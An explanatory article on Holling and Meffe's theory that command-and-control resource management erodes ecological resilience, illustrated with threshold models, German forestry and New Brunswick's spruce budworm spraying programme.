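# The pathology of command-and-control natural resource management

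## Stability, resilience and thresholds in ecosystems

Command-and-control natural resource management is centralised management that holds an ecosystem to a narrow target, such as a fixed yearly catch of fish or a forest that never burns. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe gave the phrase this meaning in 1996. They argued that such control succeeds at first, then makes the ecosystem fragile, and ends in a collapse that surprises its managers, a pattern they called a pathology. (Economists use "command and control" to mean regulation by fixed rules rather than market incentives.) The ecological part of their argument depends on a few concepts that Holling introduced in the 1970s.

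Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, contrasted two standards for judging a system. An engineer who designs a device for one task under predictable conditions wants constant performance and corrects every small departure from the goal. When outside events keep disturbing a system in unexpected ways, constancy matters less than whether the system persists, with the same species in the same relations to one another, however much their numbers swing.

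An ecosystem can be unstable yet resilient. In the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat conifer needles, is very rare for decades and then multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam fir. Holling counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, but each outbreak lets those trees grow again while young fir grows up underneath. Holling called this forest highly unstable and argued that it persists because of the instability.

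### A ball in a valley

Ecologists often picture an ecosystem as a ball on a hilly surface. The ball's position represents the system's current condition, such as the amount of algae in a lake. The floor of a valley is a stable state, to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Some systems have two or more stable states under the same external conditions. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear, with rooted plants on the bottom, or turbid and full of algae. The ridge between two valleys is a threshold. A push that leaves the ball just short of the ridge has no lasting effect, but a slightly harder push sends it into the next valley. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, cautions against taking the picture too literally, because the ball has no momentum and its speed at each moment depends only on the slope beneath it.

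The surface can also change shape, usually because of a slow variable, a quantity that changes over decades or longer and sets how the faster ones behave. In the Florida Everglades, according to Gunderson (2000), in *Ecological Resilience*, marsh plants turn over every 5 to 10 years, fires return every 10 to 20 years, and soil phosphorus, the slow variable, turns over across centuries. For some 5,000 years the marshes were poor in phosphorus, and sawgrass and wet prairie persisted through fires, droughts and freezes. Phosphorus then built up in the soil downstream of a farming area, which made the valley holding the sawgrass shallower. Fires and freezes came as before, but cattail dominates after a disturbance on enriched soil, and by the early 1980s it had taken over large stretches of that marsh.

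Meyer uses an equation short enough to work through by hand:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the fast variable and μ is a slow one. When μ is 0, the system has stable states at x = −1 and x = 1, with a threshold at 0 between them. Suppose the system sits at −1 and μ slowly rises. At μ = 0.3, the lower stable state has moved to about −0.79 and the threshold to about −0.34, so a push of 0.45 is enough to tip the system, compared with 1 at the start. At μ ≈ 0.385, the lower stable state and the threshold meet and disappear. The system then moves to the upper state, near 1.15, without a push.

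When μ is lowered again, the system stays in the upper valley at μ = 0.3 and even at μ = 0. It drops back only once μ falls below about −0.385. This difference between the thresholds for switching up and switching back is called hysteresis, and it means that the system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

Similarly, shrubs and trees such as mesquite have replaced grass on grazing land in the western United States. Holling cites a 17-year experiment there that varied grazing intensity. Once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back.

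In lakes the mechanism is chemical, as Carpenter, Walker and colleagues describe in *From Metaphor to Measurement*. When the water holds little phosphorus, oxygen stays plentiful near the bottom, and iron compounds lock phosphorus into the sediment. When the water holds a lot, algae grow thickly, die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen. The iron compounds then release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Cutting phosphorus runoff from farms back to its old level may therefore fail to clear the lake. Meyer notes that in some lakes the inflow would have to drop below zero, which is impossible, so only a different kind of intervention, such as dredging the sediment, could restore clear water.

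### Two meanings of resilience

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. If a stable state is pictured as a valley, Gunderson writes, engineering resilience depends on the slope of the valley's sides and ecological resilience on its width. In 1973, Holling had called the speed of return "stability" and used "resilience" only for the capacity to absorb disturbance. From here on, "resilience" alone means ecological resilience.

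The two often decline together. In Meyer's equation, small displacements from the lower state decay at a rate of 2 per unit of time when μ is 0, but only about 0.86 when μ is 0.3. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and many hope to use it as a warning that a threshold is near.

Nothing guarantees the link, however. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, point out that the sluggish movement which matters for ecological resilience occurs close to the threshold, and that a system can have a threshold nearby and still recover very fast from small disturbances around its stable state. An equation simpler than theirs makes this plain. Let x be the displacement from a stable state at 0, let a be the threshold, and let

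dx/dt = −k·x·(1 − x/a)

A displacement shrinks if it is smaller than the threshold a and grows if it is larger. After a small shock of 0.1, the system starts back at 99 per cent of the rate k in the wide valley (a = 10) and at 90 per cent in the narrow one (a = 1). A manager who timed recoveries from small shocks would notice a slowdown of about 9 per cent, although the largest shock the system can survive has shrunk by 90 per cent.

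Holling's field example is the semi-arid grassland of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds used to graze it in intense bursts with long gaps between them. The gaps favoured productive grasses that die in drought, and the bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive it, so the land kept both. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate cattle grazing, which always favoured the productive grasses. The land yielded more, until woody shrubs took over after a drought that it could once have withstood. Holling says that engineering resilience "might be great" in such cases, but he does not measure it.

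In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) grew yeast on sucrose, which the cells break down outside their walls and so share with their neighbours. A population below a threshold density cannot feed itself and dies out. The researchers stressed the yeast by diluting it more heavily each day or by giving it less sugar, and they measured its speed of recovery separately from its resilience, the distance to the threshold. Both fell towards zero as the population neared collapse, but for the same loss of resilience, recovery slowed less under sugar shortage than under dilution. They also simulated a population whose food supply shrank while its death rate eased. Under some conditions, it recovered faster and faster from small shocks as its resilience ran out. They suggest that this could happen to a wild species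 that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of its members.

A statement about resilience should specify "resilience of what to what", in the words of Carpenter and colleagues. In the lakes of the American Midwest, for example, it could be the resilience of the clear-water state to a sudden pulse of phosphorus after heavy rain. This resilience has a definite size in principle, the distance between the clear state and the threshold. Phosphorus in farm soils is an important slow variable because, as it builds up, it shortens this distance and also makes the pulses larger.

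The question guards against treating resilience as good in itself and against ignoring scale. Turbid lakes are very resilient, which is why so few have recovered, and Carpenter and colleagues say the same of dictatorships. A farming region that survives a drought on state aid has persisted only with an outside subsidy, and if many regions need such aid at once, the state's own resilience is in doubt.

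These concepts are clearer in theory than in practice. Brown and Williams (2015), in *Resilience and Resource Management*, found that forty years of research had produced no common agreement on how to define resilience, measure it or manage for it. Gunderson reports a dispute over whether alternative stable states exist in ecosystems that people have not altered. The evidence is better for managed ecosystems, and Brown and Williams list abrupt shifts between states in rangelands, shallow lakes and North Atlantic cod stocks. But hardly anyone knows where a threshold lies before the system has crossed it.

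### Why low variance looks like safety

Managers usually have a record of past yields. The variance of that record is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Catches of 9, 10 and 11 tonnes have the same mean as catches of 5, 10 and 15 tonnes, but a variance of about 0.7 instead of about 17. Assuming that the steadier fishery is safer can mislead managers badly when the system has two valleys, because variance measures how far the ball has moved, not where the ridge is. The same assumption would do little harm if there were only one valley.

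Holling's main example is the lake trout of Lake Michigan. From 1898 to 1940 the annual catch fluctuated around six million pounds. It then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct in the lake. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although lampreys were still scarce at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing at about the maximum sustainable level had already left the stock unable to withstand even a small additional loss. He added that without the lamprey "it would have been something else". No one can test that claim against an unfished Lake Michigan, and he chose his cases from the few with long records. Still, the fishery had shown no obvious sign of trouble during four decades of fairly steady catches.

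Holling cites an analysis of thirty years of survey data on every major forest insect in Canada. Insect populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived extreme years, while those in milder regions were more constant but coped less well with extreme years.

A change in variance can still warn of an approaching threshold. In earlier work with yeast, Dai et al. (2012) found that fluctuations in population density became larger and longer near the tipping point, as critical slowing down predicts. But in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review theoretical work in which variance falls as the threshold approaches. This happens if the slow change squeezes the valley and makes its sides steeper instead of flattening it. Falling variance can therefore occur both in a system that is becoming safer and in one that is close to collapse.

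### Why people want steady yields

It is still reasonable to want a steady yield. A pulp mill has wages and loans to pay every year, and a good long-run average catch does not support a fishing family through three bad seasons. Control often provides the steady yield they need. Holling, who became the best-known critic of this kind of management, acknowledged that insecticide spraying in eastern Canada in the 1950s and 1960s preserved the pulp and paper industry in the short term, and that salmon hatcheries on the Pacific coast quickly made catches larger and more predictable.

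People also pay for predictability when they have the choice. Australian wool growers funded a federal scheme that first reduced swings in wool prices and later supported prices, and governments added drought aid. Carpenter and colleagues describe a complex system of price supports and regulations in the American lake districts, meant to stabilise farm production and keep farming profitable. Voters have similar reasons to prefer a government that keeps the water running this year.

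An ecosystem that takes a century to recover from a collapse may count as resilient on that time scale, but, as Meyer observes, a service that returns within the next glacial cycle is of little use to people alive today. In 1973, Holling described the attempt to provide a maximum sustained catch, or a water supply that never fluctuates, as an "effective and responsible effort", but he worried that it might still raise the chance of extinction.

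## The 1996 argument, premise by premise

In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) object only to some uses of control. They call the benefits of safe houses, stored food, hand washing and medicine undeniable. By "command and control" they mean a general way of solving problems, in which somebody perceives a problem, develops a solution that controls it, and expects the solution to work directly and at most of the scales that matter. The solution can act on causes, as hygiene does, or on effects, as drugs do. Trouble starts when managers apply the same methods and expectations to a "complex, nonlinear, and poorly understood natural world".

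The argument is easier to test as a series of numbered premises:

1. Managers treat the problem as well-bounded, simple and linear, so that a given effort should have a predictable effect.
2. Their control narrows the ecosystem's natural range of variation.
3. The target output improves. Catches become steadier, for example, or insects kill fewer trees.
4. The ecosystem loses resilience, and nobody notices because the output looks healthy.
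5. The agency in charge cuts research and monitoring, concentrates on making control more efficient, and loses touch with the ecosystem.
6. Industry and the public invest in the steady output and come to depend on it.
7. A shock that the ecosystem could once have absorbed brings a collapse.
8. People respond by demanding more control, which deepens the problem.

In Holling's account, Pacific salmon went through much of this sequence. The larger, steadier catches from hatcheries (premise 3) attracted investment and more fishing (premise 6). The extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry then depended on a few hatchery stocks (premise 4), whose productivity began to fall while ocean conditions were changing (premise 7).

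### Which premises the conclusion needs

Premises 2, 3, 4 and 7 are mainly ecological. Premise 1 is about what managers believe, and premises 5, 6 and 8 are about institutions. Holling and Meffe define the pathology ecologically, as the loss of resilience that follows when the range of natural variation shrinks. They call the changes in agencies and society an "ultimate pathology", which grows out of the early success.

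The conclusion depends on premise 4. If tight control did not reduce an ecosystem's resilience, a manager could hold the ecosystem steady indefinitely, and a complacent agency would do it little harm. Premise 2 is also necessary, because resilience can fall for other reasons. Heavy fishing, for example, may have weakened Lake Michigan's lake trout whether or not the catch was steady.

The institutional premises explain why nobody acts in time to prevent a collapse. Without premise 5, the collapse would be avoidable, because an agency that kept measuring the slow variables might loosen its control first. Holling points out that the pessimistic conclusion also assumes agencies have no other way to manage. He rejects that assumption, as do Holling and Meffe, who recommend incentives, more flexible agencies and a "golden rule" of keeping critical kinds of natural variation.

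Premise 1 needs some care because simplification may not be a mistake in itself. *In Quest of a Theory of Adaptive Change* (Holling, Gunderson and Ludwig) reports that a small set of variables could explain every regional crisis the three had studied. Holling's memoir, *A Journey of Discovery* (2006), puts the number at three to five, provided that they change at very different speeds. A manager may therefore do well with a model of four variables if one of them is the slow variable, but may never see the threshold coming if all the variables tracked are fast, even if there are fifty of them.

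Premise 4, in its strict form, requires a second stable state that the ecosystem can shift into. In 1985 the ecologists Sousa and Connell searched published records of animal and plant populations for signs of multiple stable states and found none. Holling recalls that their result stopped the idea of resilience "dead" among population ecologists. He objected that they had ignored the mechanisms that create such states and that their records were too short. Their budworm data covered 45 years, roughly one cycle of outbreak and recovery. He argued that a proper test needed yearly budworm counts over several generations of trees, or perhaps a century and a half.

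The objection is reasonable, and Holling points to later evidence from lakes, coral reefs and centuries-long environmental records. But the objection also makes premise 4 hard to check in any particular case. Few managed ecosystems have 150 years of yearly data, so population records can seldom confirm or refute the premise. Holling concedes that his own field evidence in 1973 was "only suggestive", although he considered the evidence on mechanisms excellent.

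Even a clear collapse after decades of control may have a cause other than lost variation. A fishery, for example, may collapse because its owners lobbied for excessive quotas. Holling and colleagues describe this kind of political explanation, in which powerful minorities obtain subsidies and policies that deplete a resource for their own benefit. They accept politics as a fundamental cause of such failures and treat the narrow outlook of experts as a contributing cause.

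### Scott's account of German forestry

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described a similar sequence in the forests of Prussia and Saxony. His account begins in the late eighteenth century, when officials feared a shortage of wood and of the revenue it brought. Foresters traditionally divided a forest into as many plots of equal size as the trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. But the amount of wood varied from plot to plot, which made income hard to predict.

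Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a more precise method. His assistants walked side by side through a carefully chosen sample plot, carrying colour-coded nails for five sizes of tree, and marked each tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size in the plot. Mathematicians calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size. Foresters could then use tables built on these figures to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

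The tables covered only commercial wood (premise 1). Foresters then began to make the forest resemble the tables (premise 2). They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age, often of a single species, in straight rows. Norway spruce and Scots pine replaced old forests that had been about three-quarters broadleaf. Local peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but the first crop of timber was a great success (premise 3). It reversed the decline in the wood supply and was so profitable that foresters made little effort to bring back mixed forest. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so the success lasted a long time.

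The damage to the timber itself became obvious only after foresters had planted the second crop of conifers. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters had cleared away the dead wood and underbrush, which enriched the soil and sheltered the birds, mammals and insects that helped to build it. The first crop had apparently grown so well because it was using up nutrients that the old forest had accumulated. Soil fertility was the slow variable, and good harvests hid its decline (premise 4). The uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialise in spruce.

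Foresters responded with what they called "forest hygiene" (premise 8) while continuing to plant a single species of conifer. They put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, and reintroduced several species of spider.

The case fits premise 7 less well, because Scott describes a gradual decline in growth, without a decisive shock or a shift to another stable state. The estimated loss is also measured against the first spruce crop, which grew on stored nutrients at a rate that was never sustainable. Comparing production with that of the overcut mixed forests the spruce replaced would be more informative. Scott presents the story as a metaphor for how powerful institutions simplify what they manage, and it is less useful for measuring the resulting losses.

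A more recent shock is the huge dieback of German trees that Gabriel Popkin describes in *Science* and attributes to climate change. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reproduces the opening of the article. On one hillside in eastern Germany, brambles replaced tall, neatly arranged Norway spruce within four years. Premise 7 predicts this, but a single hillside cannot show whether a mixed forest would have survived the same conditions.

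### Cox's four paths

Twenty years after the original paper, Michael Cox of Dartmouth College tried to make the theory precise enough to test. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, combined Holling and Meffe's argument with Scott's and with a 2006 review of failures in resource management by James Acheson. Cox listed the elements of each account and drew numbered arrows to show which element leads to which. A researcher can then check each element separately in a real case. The arrows form four paths:

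- The enabling path sets out the conditions in which a government adopts a technical fix. Holling and Meffe supply the complex and poorly understood system. Scott and Acheson supply a central authority, experts with a professional interest in one kind of solution, and local people with too little power to resist. Scott alone adds "high modernism", an uncritical faith in comprehensive planning.
- The panacea path comes from Scott and Acheson. Officials apply the same fix everywhere, and it suits some places badly. On Bali, for example, agricultural specialists made changes to rice irrigation that worked badly with local pest control and soils.
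- The suppression path holds that control removes variation and functions on which the system depends. All three accounts include this suppression and the decline that follows, but only Holling and Meffe and Scott include a loss of resilience.
- The lock-in path explains why managers treat symptoms and keep the failing form of control. Holling and Meffe say the most about it. Scott does not discuss the process explicitly, but Cox regards forest hygiene as an example.

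Premises 2, 4 and 7 belong to the suppression path, and premises 6 and 8 to lock-in. The panacea path is a different kind of failure, because the fix adds something that clashes with local conditions instead of removing something already there. A pest control programme designed separately for every valley would avoid the panacea failure but could still lower resilience.

Cox also distinguishes two versions of the suppression path. In Holling and Meffe's version, the lost resilience matters once a disturbance arrives. Scott argues that a formal plan relies on processes it cannot create, so a plan that suppresses them will fail even without a disturbance. German spruce better supports Scott's version, since growth declined even without a storm or drought.

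Cox sets aside the economists' sense of "command and control" in favor of the one he finds in Holling and Meffe, a "problematically large degree" of central authority and control. He points out that small fishing communities often impose technology rules on themselves, and that it would be odd to call this command from above. Holling and Meffe use the term less consistently than he implies. In their abstract, they explain "command and control" with "regulations" in brackets and propose incentives as the remedy, the same contrast economists draw.

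Under Cox's definition, control counts as command and control only when there is a problematic amount of it. Command and control then causes problems by definition, and no case could count against the theory. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to identify the control first, for instance by a narrow target that managers held for years, and only then look at what happened to the ecosystem.

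Centralisation may also matter less than the name suggests. In Cox's list of elements, central authority comes from Scott and Acheson, and premises 2 to 4 do not depend on who exercises the control. African ranchers, for example, lowered the resilience of their grassland by stocking it at a steady rate. Cox cites research on groundwater users in Colorado and a fishing village in the Dominican Republic to show that local communities can also choose technical fixes for symptoms over more basic solutions. Many private companies are as hierarchical as a state agency and simplify the land they manage in the same way.

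### Three readings of the argument

The argument could mean that control always fails, that it tends to fail under certain conditions, or that it always does hidden harm, which its benefits may still outweigh.

Holling writes that fixed rules for constant yields produce systems that gradually lose resilience and suddenly break down, which suggests that control always fails. But he also finds something "inherently wrong" with that conclusion, because the only remedy would be for humanity to go back to living as "children of nature". Holling and Meffe's examples of housing, food storage and medicine are also hard to reconcile with it. Holling and colleagues treat the survival of human societies as a paradox because, if the pathology is as common as it seems, exploited resources should have collapsed on a far larger scale. Part of the answer may be that the pathology can be temporary, as Holling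 came to think in the 1980s after seeing crises force agencies and industries to learn and change course.

Holling's evidence for a hidden drawback comes from physiology. He collected published data on the range of internal body temperatures that different animals can survive. The range is about 40°C for cold-blooded animals on land, which experience the most variable temperatures, about 30°C for those in water, and only about 20°C for birds and mammals, which keep their temperature almost constant. He concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" lowers resilience in the regulated part of the system.

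Birds and mammals still flourish. A steady internal temperature lets them stay active in both hot and cold surroundings and live in places that cold-blooded animals cannot. This tolerance of change outside the body has been worth more to them than the tolerance of internal change they lost. By analogy, a manager might reasonably give up some resilience in one part of an ecosystem to gain something more valuable elsewhere. Premise 4 also concerns a single ecosystem before and after a manager narrows its variation. The data compare groups of species with long, separate evolutionary histories, so they cannot show that resilience must fall in that ecosystem.

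The 1996 paper best supports the conditional reading. Holling and Meffe write that command and control "usually" has unforeseen consequences, and the conditions they stress are complexity, nonlinearity and poor understanding. Scott is similarly careful. He says he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning, and he reserves his harshest judgement for authoritarian states with utopian plans. But "usually" is a claim about frequency, and Holling and Meffe support it with several examples of failure, which cannot show how often control succeeds.

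Cox also rejects the idea that less control is always better. With no control at all, users of a shared resource may overexploit it, which is known as the tragedy of the commons. Some simplification is also unavoidable, because an agency that tried to measure everything about an ecosystem would probably run out of money before it achieved anything. Cox thinks it is more useful to ask how much control to apply and what kind.

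### When a single goal protects the rest

In the suppression path, managers will sacrifice the parts of a system they do not manage for the sake of the part they do. Cox objects that the managed part sometimes depends on the rest of the system, so managers have to look after the rest too. Much of the US Endangered Species Act follows this logic. A species needs its habitat, so managers who save the species should also protect the other plants and animals that live there. Cox notes that conservationists have long disagreed about whether managing for one species works better than managing for a whole ecosystem, and does not take a side.

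Managing for a single goal protects the rest of a system only when damage to the rest affects the goal soon enough for managers to connect the two and act. In the German forests, this happened too late. Timber depends on fertile soil just as an owl depends on nesting sites, yet foresters degraded the soil in pursuit of timber. The consequences took about a century to become clear, longer than any forester's career.

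Substitutes can also break the connection between protecting a species and protecting its habitat. Wild salmon need healthy rivers, but once managers could breed salmon in hatcheries, catches rose while wild stocks disappeared. A nesting box removes one reason to keep a hollow tree. The logic of the Endangered Species Act is strongest for a species that nobody can keep alive outside its natural habitat.

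Survival is also a much less restrictive goal than a constant yield. A population can survive while its numbers rise and fall widely, as the budworm's do, so managers can aim for survival without narrowing natural variation. They may still narrow it, for example by keeping fire out of a forest to protect a bird that nests in old trees. Cox's objection therefore works well against the claim that any single goal is harmful, but it is a much weaker defense of managing for the same output every year.

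## Pest spraying and the spruce budworm

The pathology can begin when a manager suppresses a fast variable, such as the number of insects, because it causes the visible damage. A slow variable, such as the age of the forest, then keeps increasing because the damage that used to reset it has stopped, much as fuel builds up where crews put out every fire. Holling and his colleagues developed this explanation most fully for New Brunswick, a Canadian province that sprayed its forests against the spruce budworm for four decades.

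### Four decades of spraying

New Brunswick began spraying from the air in 1952, as a budworm outbreak was building. Mitchell and Roberts (1984) explain in *A Case Study of the Use of Fenitrothion in New Brunswick* that the province's paper mills needed a constant annual harvest of spruce and fir, which the outbreaks threatened to interrupt. Aircraft mainly sprayed DDT at first, and it seemed to work, with the outbreak shrinking from about 2.5 million hectares in 1956 to 160,000 in 1962. DDT also badly damaged the Atlantic salmon fishery. McLaughlin writes in *Green Shoots* that opposition to the spraying began in sportsmen's organisations. The province last used DDT in 1968 and turned to insecticides that break down faster, chiefly fenitrothion.

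By then the outbreak was growing again, and by 1973 it affected most of the province. The table compares the area sprayed each year with the area where trees lost at least 30 per cent of their new needles.

| Year | Sprayed (million hectares) | Defoliated (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 1971 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1972 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1973 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1975 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
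| 1976 | 4.2 | 0.69 |
| 1977 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 1978 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1979 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

Mitchell and Roberts found no correlation between the amount of insecticide used and defoliation in later years. This is weak evidence that spraying failed, because managers spray most when insects are most numerous, which would hide any benefit. Their estimate of total damage is more informative. The forest lost about as much wood as a single uncontrolled outbreak would have destroyed, but over many years, so the mills could keep cutting. Spraying apparently made the harvest steadier without increasing it.

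That steadiness had some value. *An assessment of risks posed by spruce budworm (Choristoneura fumiferana) in eastern Canada* (Brandt, Porter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outbreak during the same period on Cape Breton Island, Nova Scotia, left only 10 per cent of the balsam fir in the highlands alive. But New Brunswick could not easily stop spraying. When the programme ended in 1993, aircraft had treated 97 per cent of the province's 6.2 million hectares of forest at least once, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Q&A* (2023).

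### A model of the budworm

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, explained the outbreaks with an equation for the number of budworm larvae per acre, B:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − bB²/(a² + B²)

The first term is growth, which occurs at the rate r when the population is small and slows to zero as the population approaches K, the number of larvae that the foliage can feed. The second term is the number of larvae that birds and other predators eat. They eat at most b larvae per acre in a year, and half that when the density is a. The squares make the predation curve S-shaped. Birds mostly overlook a rare insect, start to search for it once it is common, and eventually can eat no more.

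At a resting point, growth equals predation and B stays constant. Apart from the case where there are no budworms, dividing both terms by B gives

r(1 − B/K) = bB/(a² + B²)

The equation becomes simpler if x = B/a measures the budworm population in multiples of a. Multiplying both sides by a/b then leaves only two parameters, R = ar/b and Q = K/a:

R(1 − x/Q) = x/(1 + x²)

The left side is growth per larva, a straight line that falls from R to zero at x = Q. The right side is the risk that a predator eats any given larva. It rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 1 and then declines, because birds that are already full eat a smaller share of a growing population. The population holds steady where the line crosses the curve.

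With Q = 20 and R = 0.5, there are three:

- At x ≈ 0.76, predators hold the budworm at a low, stable level.
- At x ≈ 1.5, there is an unstable resting point, which is the threshold for an outbreak.
- At x ≈ 17.8, there is a stable outbreak, limited only by food.

The low state disappears at R ≈ 0.53. At R = 0.6, the line passes above the peak of the curve, and only the outbreak state remains, near 18.2. Returning R to 0.5 does not end the outbreak, because the outbreak state persists until R falls to about 0.20.

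The low state loses resilience well before it disappears. At R = 0.3, budworm numbers would have to rise about twelvefold to cross the threshold, but at R = 0.5 they would only have to double. An influx of moths from elsewhere could do this. A run of warm, dry summers could also start an outbreak by raising the budworm's growth rate r, and therefore R.

### Why a maturing forest raises R

Predators search for larvae branch by branch, so they eat half their maximum at a fixed number of larvae per branch. The same density measured in larvae per acre, a, therefore grows in proportion to the total branch area. K grows in the same proportion because more branches feed more larvae, so Q = K/a stays the same. b does not grow, because territorial behaviour and other limits keep the number of birds from increasing with the forest. As a result, R = ar/b rises in proportion to the total branch area.

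The 1978 paper estimates that predators can eat up to 43,200 larvae per acre per year, and that they eat half of that when there are about 1.11 larvae per branch. It puts the budworm's growth rate at 1.52 per year. In a young forest with 5,000 branches per acre, 1.11 larvae per branch amounts to 5,550 larvae per acre, which multiply at a rate of about 8,400 a year. Predators eat 21,600 a year, so the population falls. In a mature forest with 25,440 branches per acre, the same density amounts to about 28,200 larvae, which multiply at a rate of about 42,900 a year. Predators still eat only 21,600, so the population grows. R is then about 0.99, nearly twice the level at which the low state disappears.

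### Why the spraying could not stop

Without spraying, an outbreak kills trees, the branch area shrinks, and R falls until predators regain control in the young forest that follows. Spraying that saves the foliage keeps R from falling. If R stays at 0.6, the budworm has no low state to return to, and the survivors multiply as soon as spraying stops. Ludwig and colleagues show that partial control can keep budworm, branches and foliage all at fairly high levels, which they identify with the "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick.

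Clark, Jones and Holling (1979), in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, tested this with a much more detailed simulation that divided 4.5 million hectares of New Brunswick into 265 areas and let moths fly between them. Under the province's rules for spraying and logging, the simulated forest slowly eroded while a moderate infestation persisted, as happened in reality. The forest stayed green only as long as the insecticide kept killing budworm. Genetic resistance, mistakes in spraying or a legal limit on doses could each have brought back the outbreak.

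In this model, the danger comes from keeping the forest mature. An unmanaged forest also loses resilience as it grows, but an outbreak eventually makes it young again, as logging can. In one simulation by Clark and colleagues, loggers cut enough old trees to keep the branch area below the level at which the low state disappears. The average area sprayed each year fell from 25 per cent of the region to 2 per cent, but the wood supply became erratic and unemployment at the mills rose.

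The timing of spraying also matters. At R = 0.5, a manager would have to kill about 92 per cent of the budworm during a full outbreak to get below the threshold. At x = 2, killing slightly more than a quarter would be enough, and predators would then reduce the population further. But once R exceeds 0.53, no single treatment has a lasting effect, however early it is applied.

Clark and colleagues simulated a similar approach. They added 25 per cent mortality among large larvae, but only while budworm were scarce and the forest was approaching the dangerous level of maturity. They imagined doing this with a virus that infects only the budworm or by encouraging more birds. After conventional spraying had brought the first outbreak under control, the extra mortality almost eliminated the need for further spraying.

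### Royama's alternative

According to Brandt and colleagues, the ecologist T. Royama proposed in 1984 that a wide range of natural enemies is enough to produce regular budworm outbreaks, without the forest having to mature and die. In this account, budworms multiply while their enemies are scarce, the enemies catch up after a delay and reduce the budworms, and then the enemies decline too. This produces a slow cycle with no threshold and so much momentum that managers can do little to change it. If this is right, spraying in New Brunswick probably neither prevented the outbreak nor prolonged it much, and the case is poor evidence for the pathology.

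The way outbreaks end supports Royama. The calculations above used Q = 20 for simplicity, but the detailed field estimate was about 300. With that value, the model's outbreak state persists until the forest has lost about 97 per cent of the branch area it had when the outbreak began. Ludwig and colleagues also modelled the health of the trees, and with realistic values the modelled outbreaks still ended in the collapse of the forest. But in most of the budworm's range, outbreaks end with slower tree growth and few deaths. Tree-ring studies in Minnesota and northwestern Ontario found that about half of the surviving trees showed no obvious sign of heavy defoliation in any given outbreak. These studies can only sample survivors, so they understate the damage, but they show that many outbreaks end while plenty of foliage remains. The model fits New Brunswick better than most places because balsam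 fir is common there and dies more easily than spruce.

The geography of the 1970s outbreak also makes it hard to blame the outbreak on local spraying. Defoliation peaked at more than 28 million hectares in Quebec in 1975 and at 18.8 million in Ontario in 1980. New Brunswick would probably have had an outbreak in those years whatever it had done in the 1950s. Spraying may still have made the infestation last longer, and Clark and colleagues suspected that moths from sprayed forests on the mainland had spread it to Newfoundland.

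Later evidence has weakened Royama's account as well. A new outbreak began in Quebec in 2006, after about two decades in which budworm were scarce. If a shortage of natural enemies had let the budworm multiply, researchers should have found fewer of those enemies, but so far they have found no decline.

Brandt and colleagues conclude that neither explanation is adequate and favour a hybrid. They consider it well established that a threshold exists, and recent data put it at three to five larvae per branch in the fourth stage of growth. The threshold exists partly because moths find mates more easily as their numbers rise, an effect the 1978 model left out. It remains uncertain whether the threshold falls as the forest matures, and the case for the pathology depends heavily on whether it does.

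### Spraying before an outbreak

Since 2014, New Brunswick has tried to stop outbreaks before they start. Under its early intervention strategy, crews collect branches from many sites and count the young larvae. Aircraft then spray places where numbers are rising, before they exceed about seven second-stage larvae per branch. The aircraft spray Btk, a bacterial insecticide, or tebufenozide, a synthetic hormone that disrupts moulting. Both are much more specific to caterpillars than the older chemicals. Quebec instead waits until trees show damage, then sprays to keep valuable stands alive. It sprayed 742,000 hectares for this purpose in 2021. Kanoti (2025), in *2025 Maine Spruce Budworm Update*, notes that early intervention should require less spraying overall, because later treatment has to cover larger areas.

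Brandt and colleagues report that the strategy has so far limited budworm numbers across New Brunswick, even though the province borders Quebec, with no sign that natural enemies are disappearing. They are less sure about Newfoundland, where large numbers of moths periodically arrive from Quebec.

Maine also adopted the strategy. After a 2024 survey suggested that budworm had reached the threshold on more than 300,000 acres (about 120,000 hectares), the state and landowners treated about 241,000 acres in 2025. Budworm numbers then fell enough for the state to plan a much smaller programme for 2026. The Maine Monitor reports that aircraft treated about another 70,000 acres in June and that results are due late the following winter.

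Early intervention also depends on how neighbouring land is managed. In May 2026, the Government of Nova Scotia (2026) announced spraying on about 1,200 hectares around Pleasant Bay, on Cape Breton Island. Until recently, the infestation had been confined to the nearby national park, where the federal parks agency had declined to intervene early.

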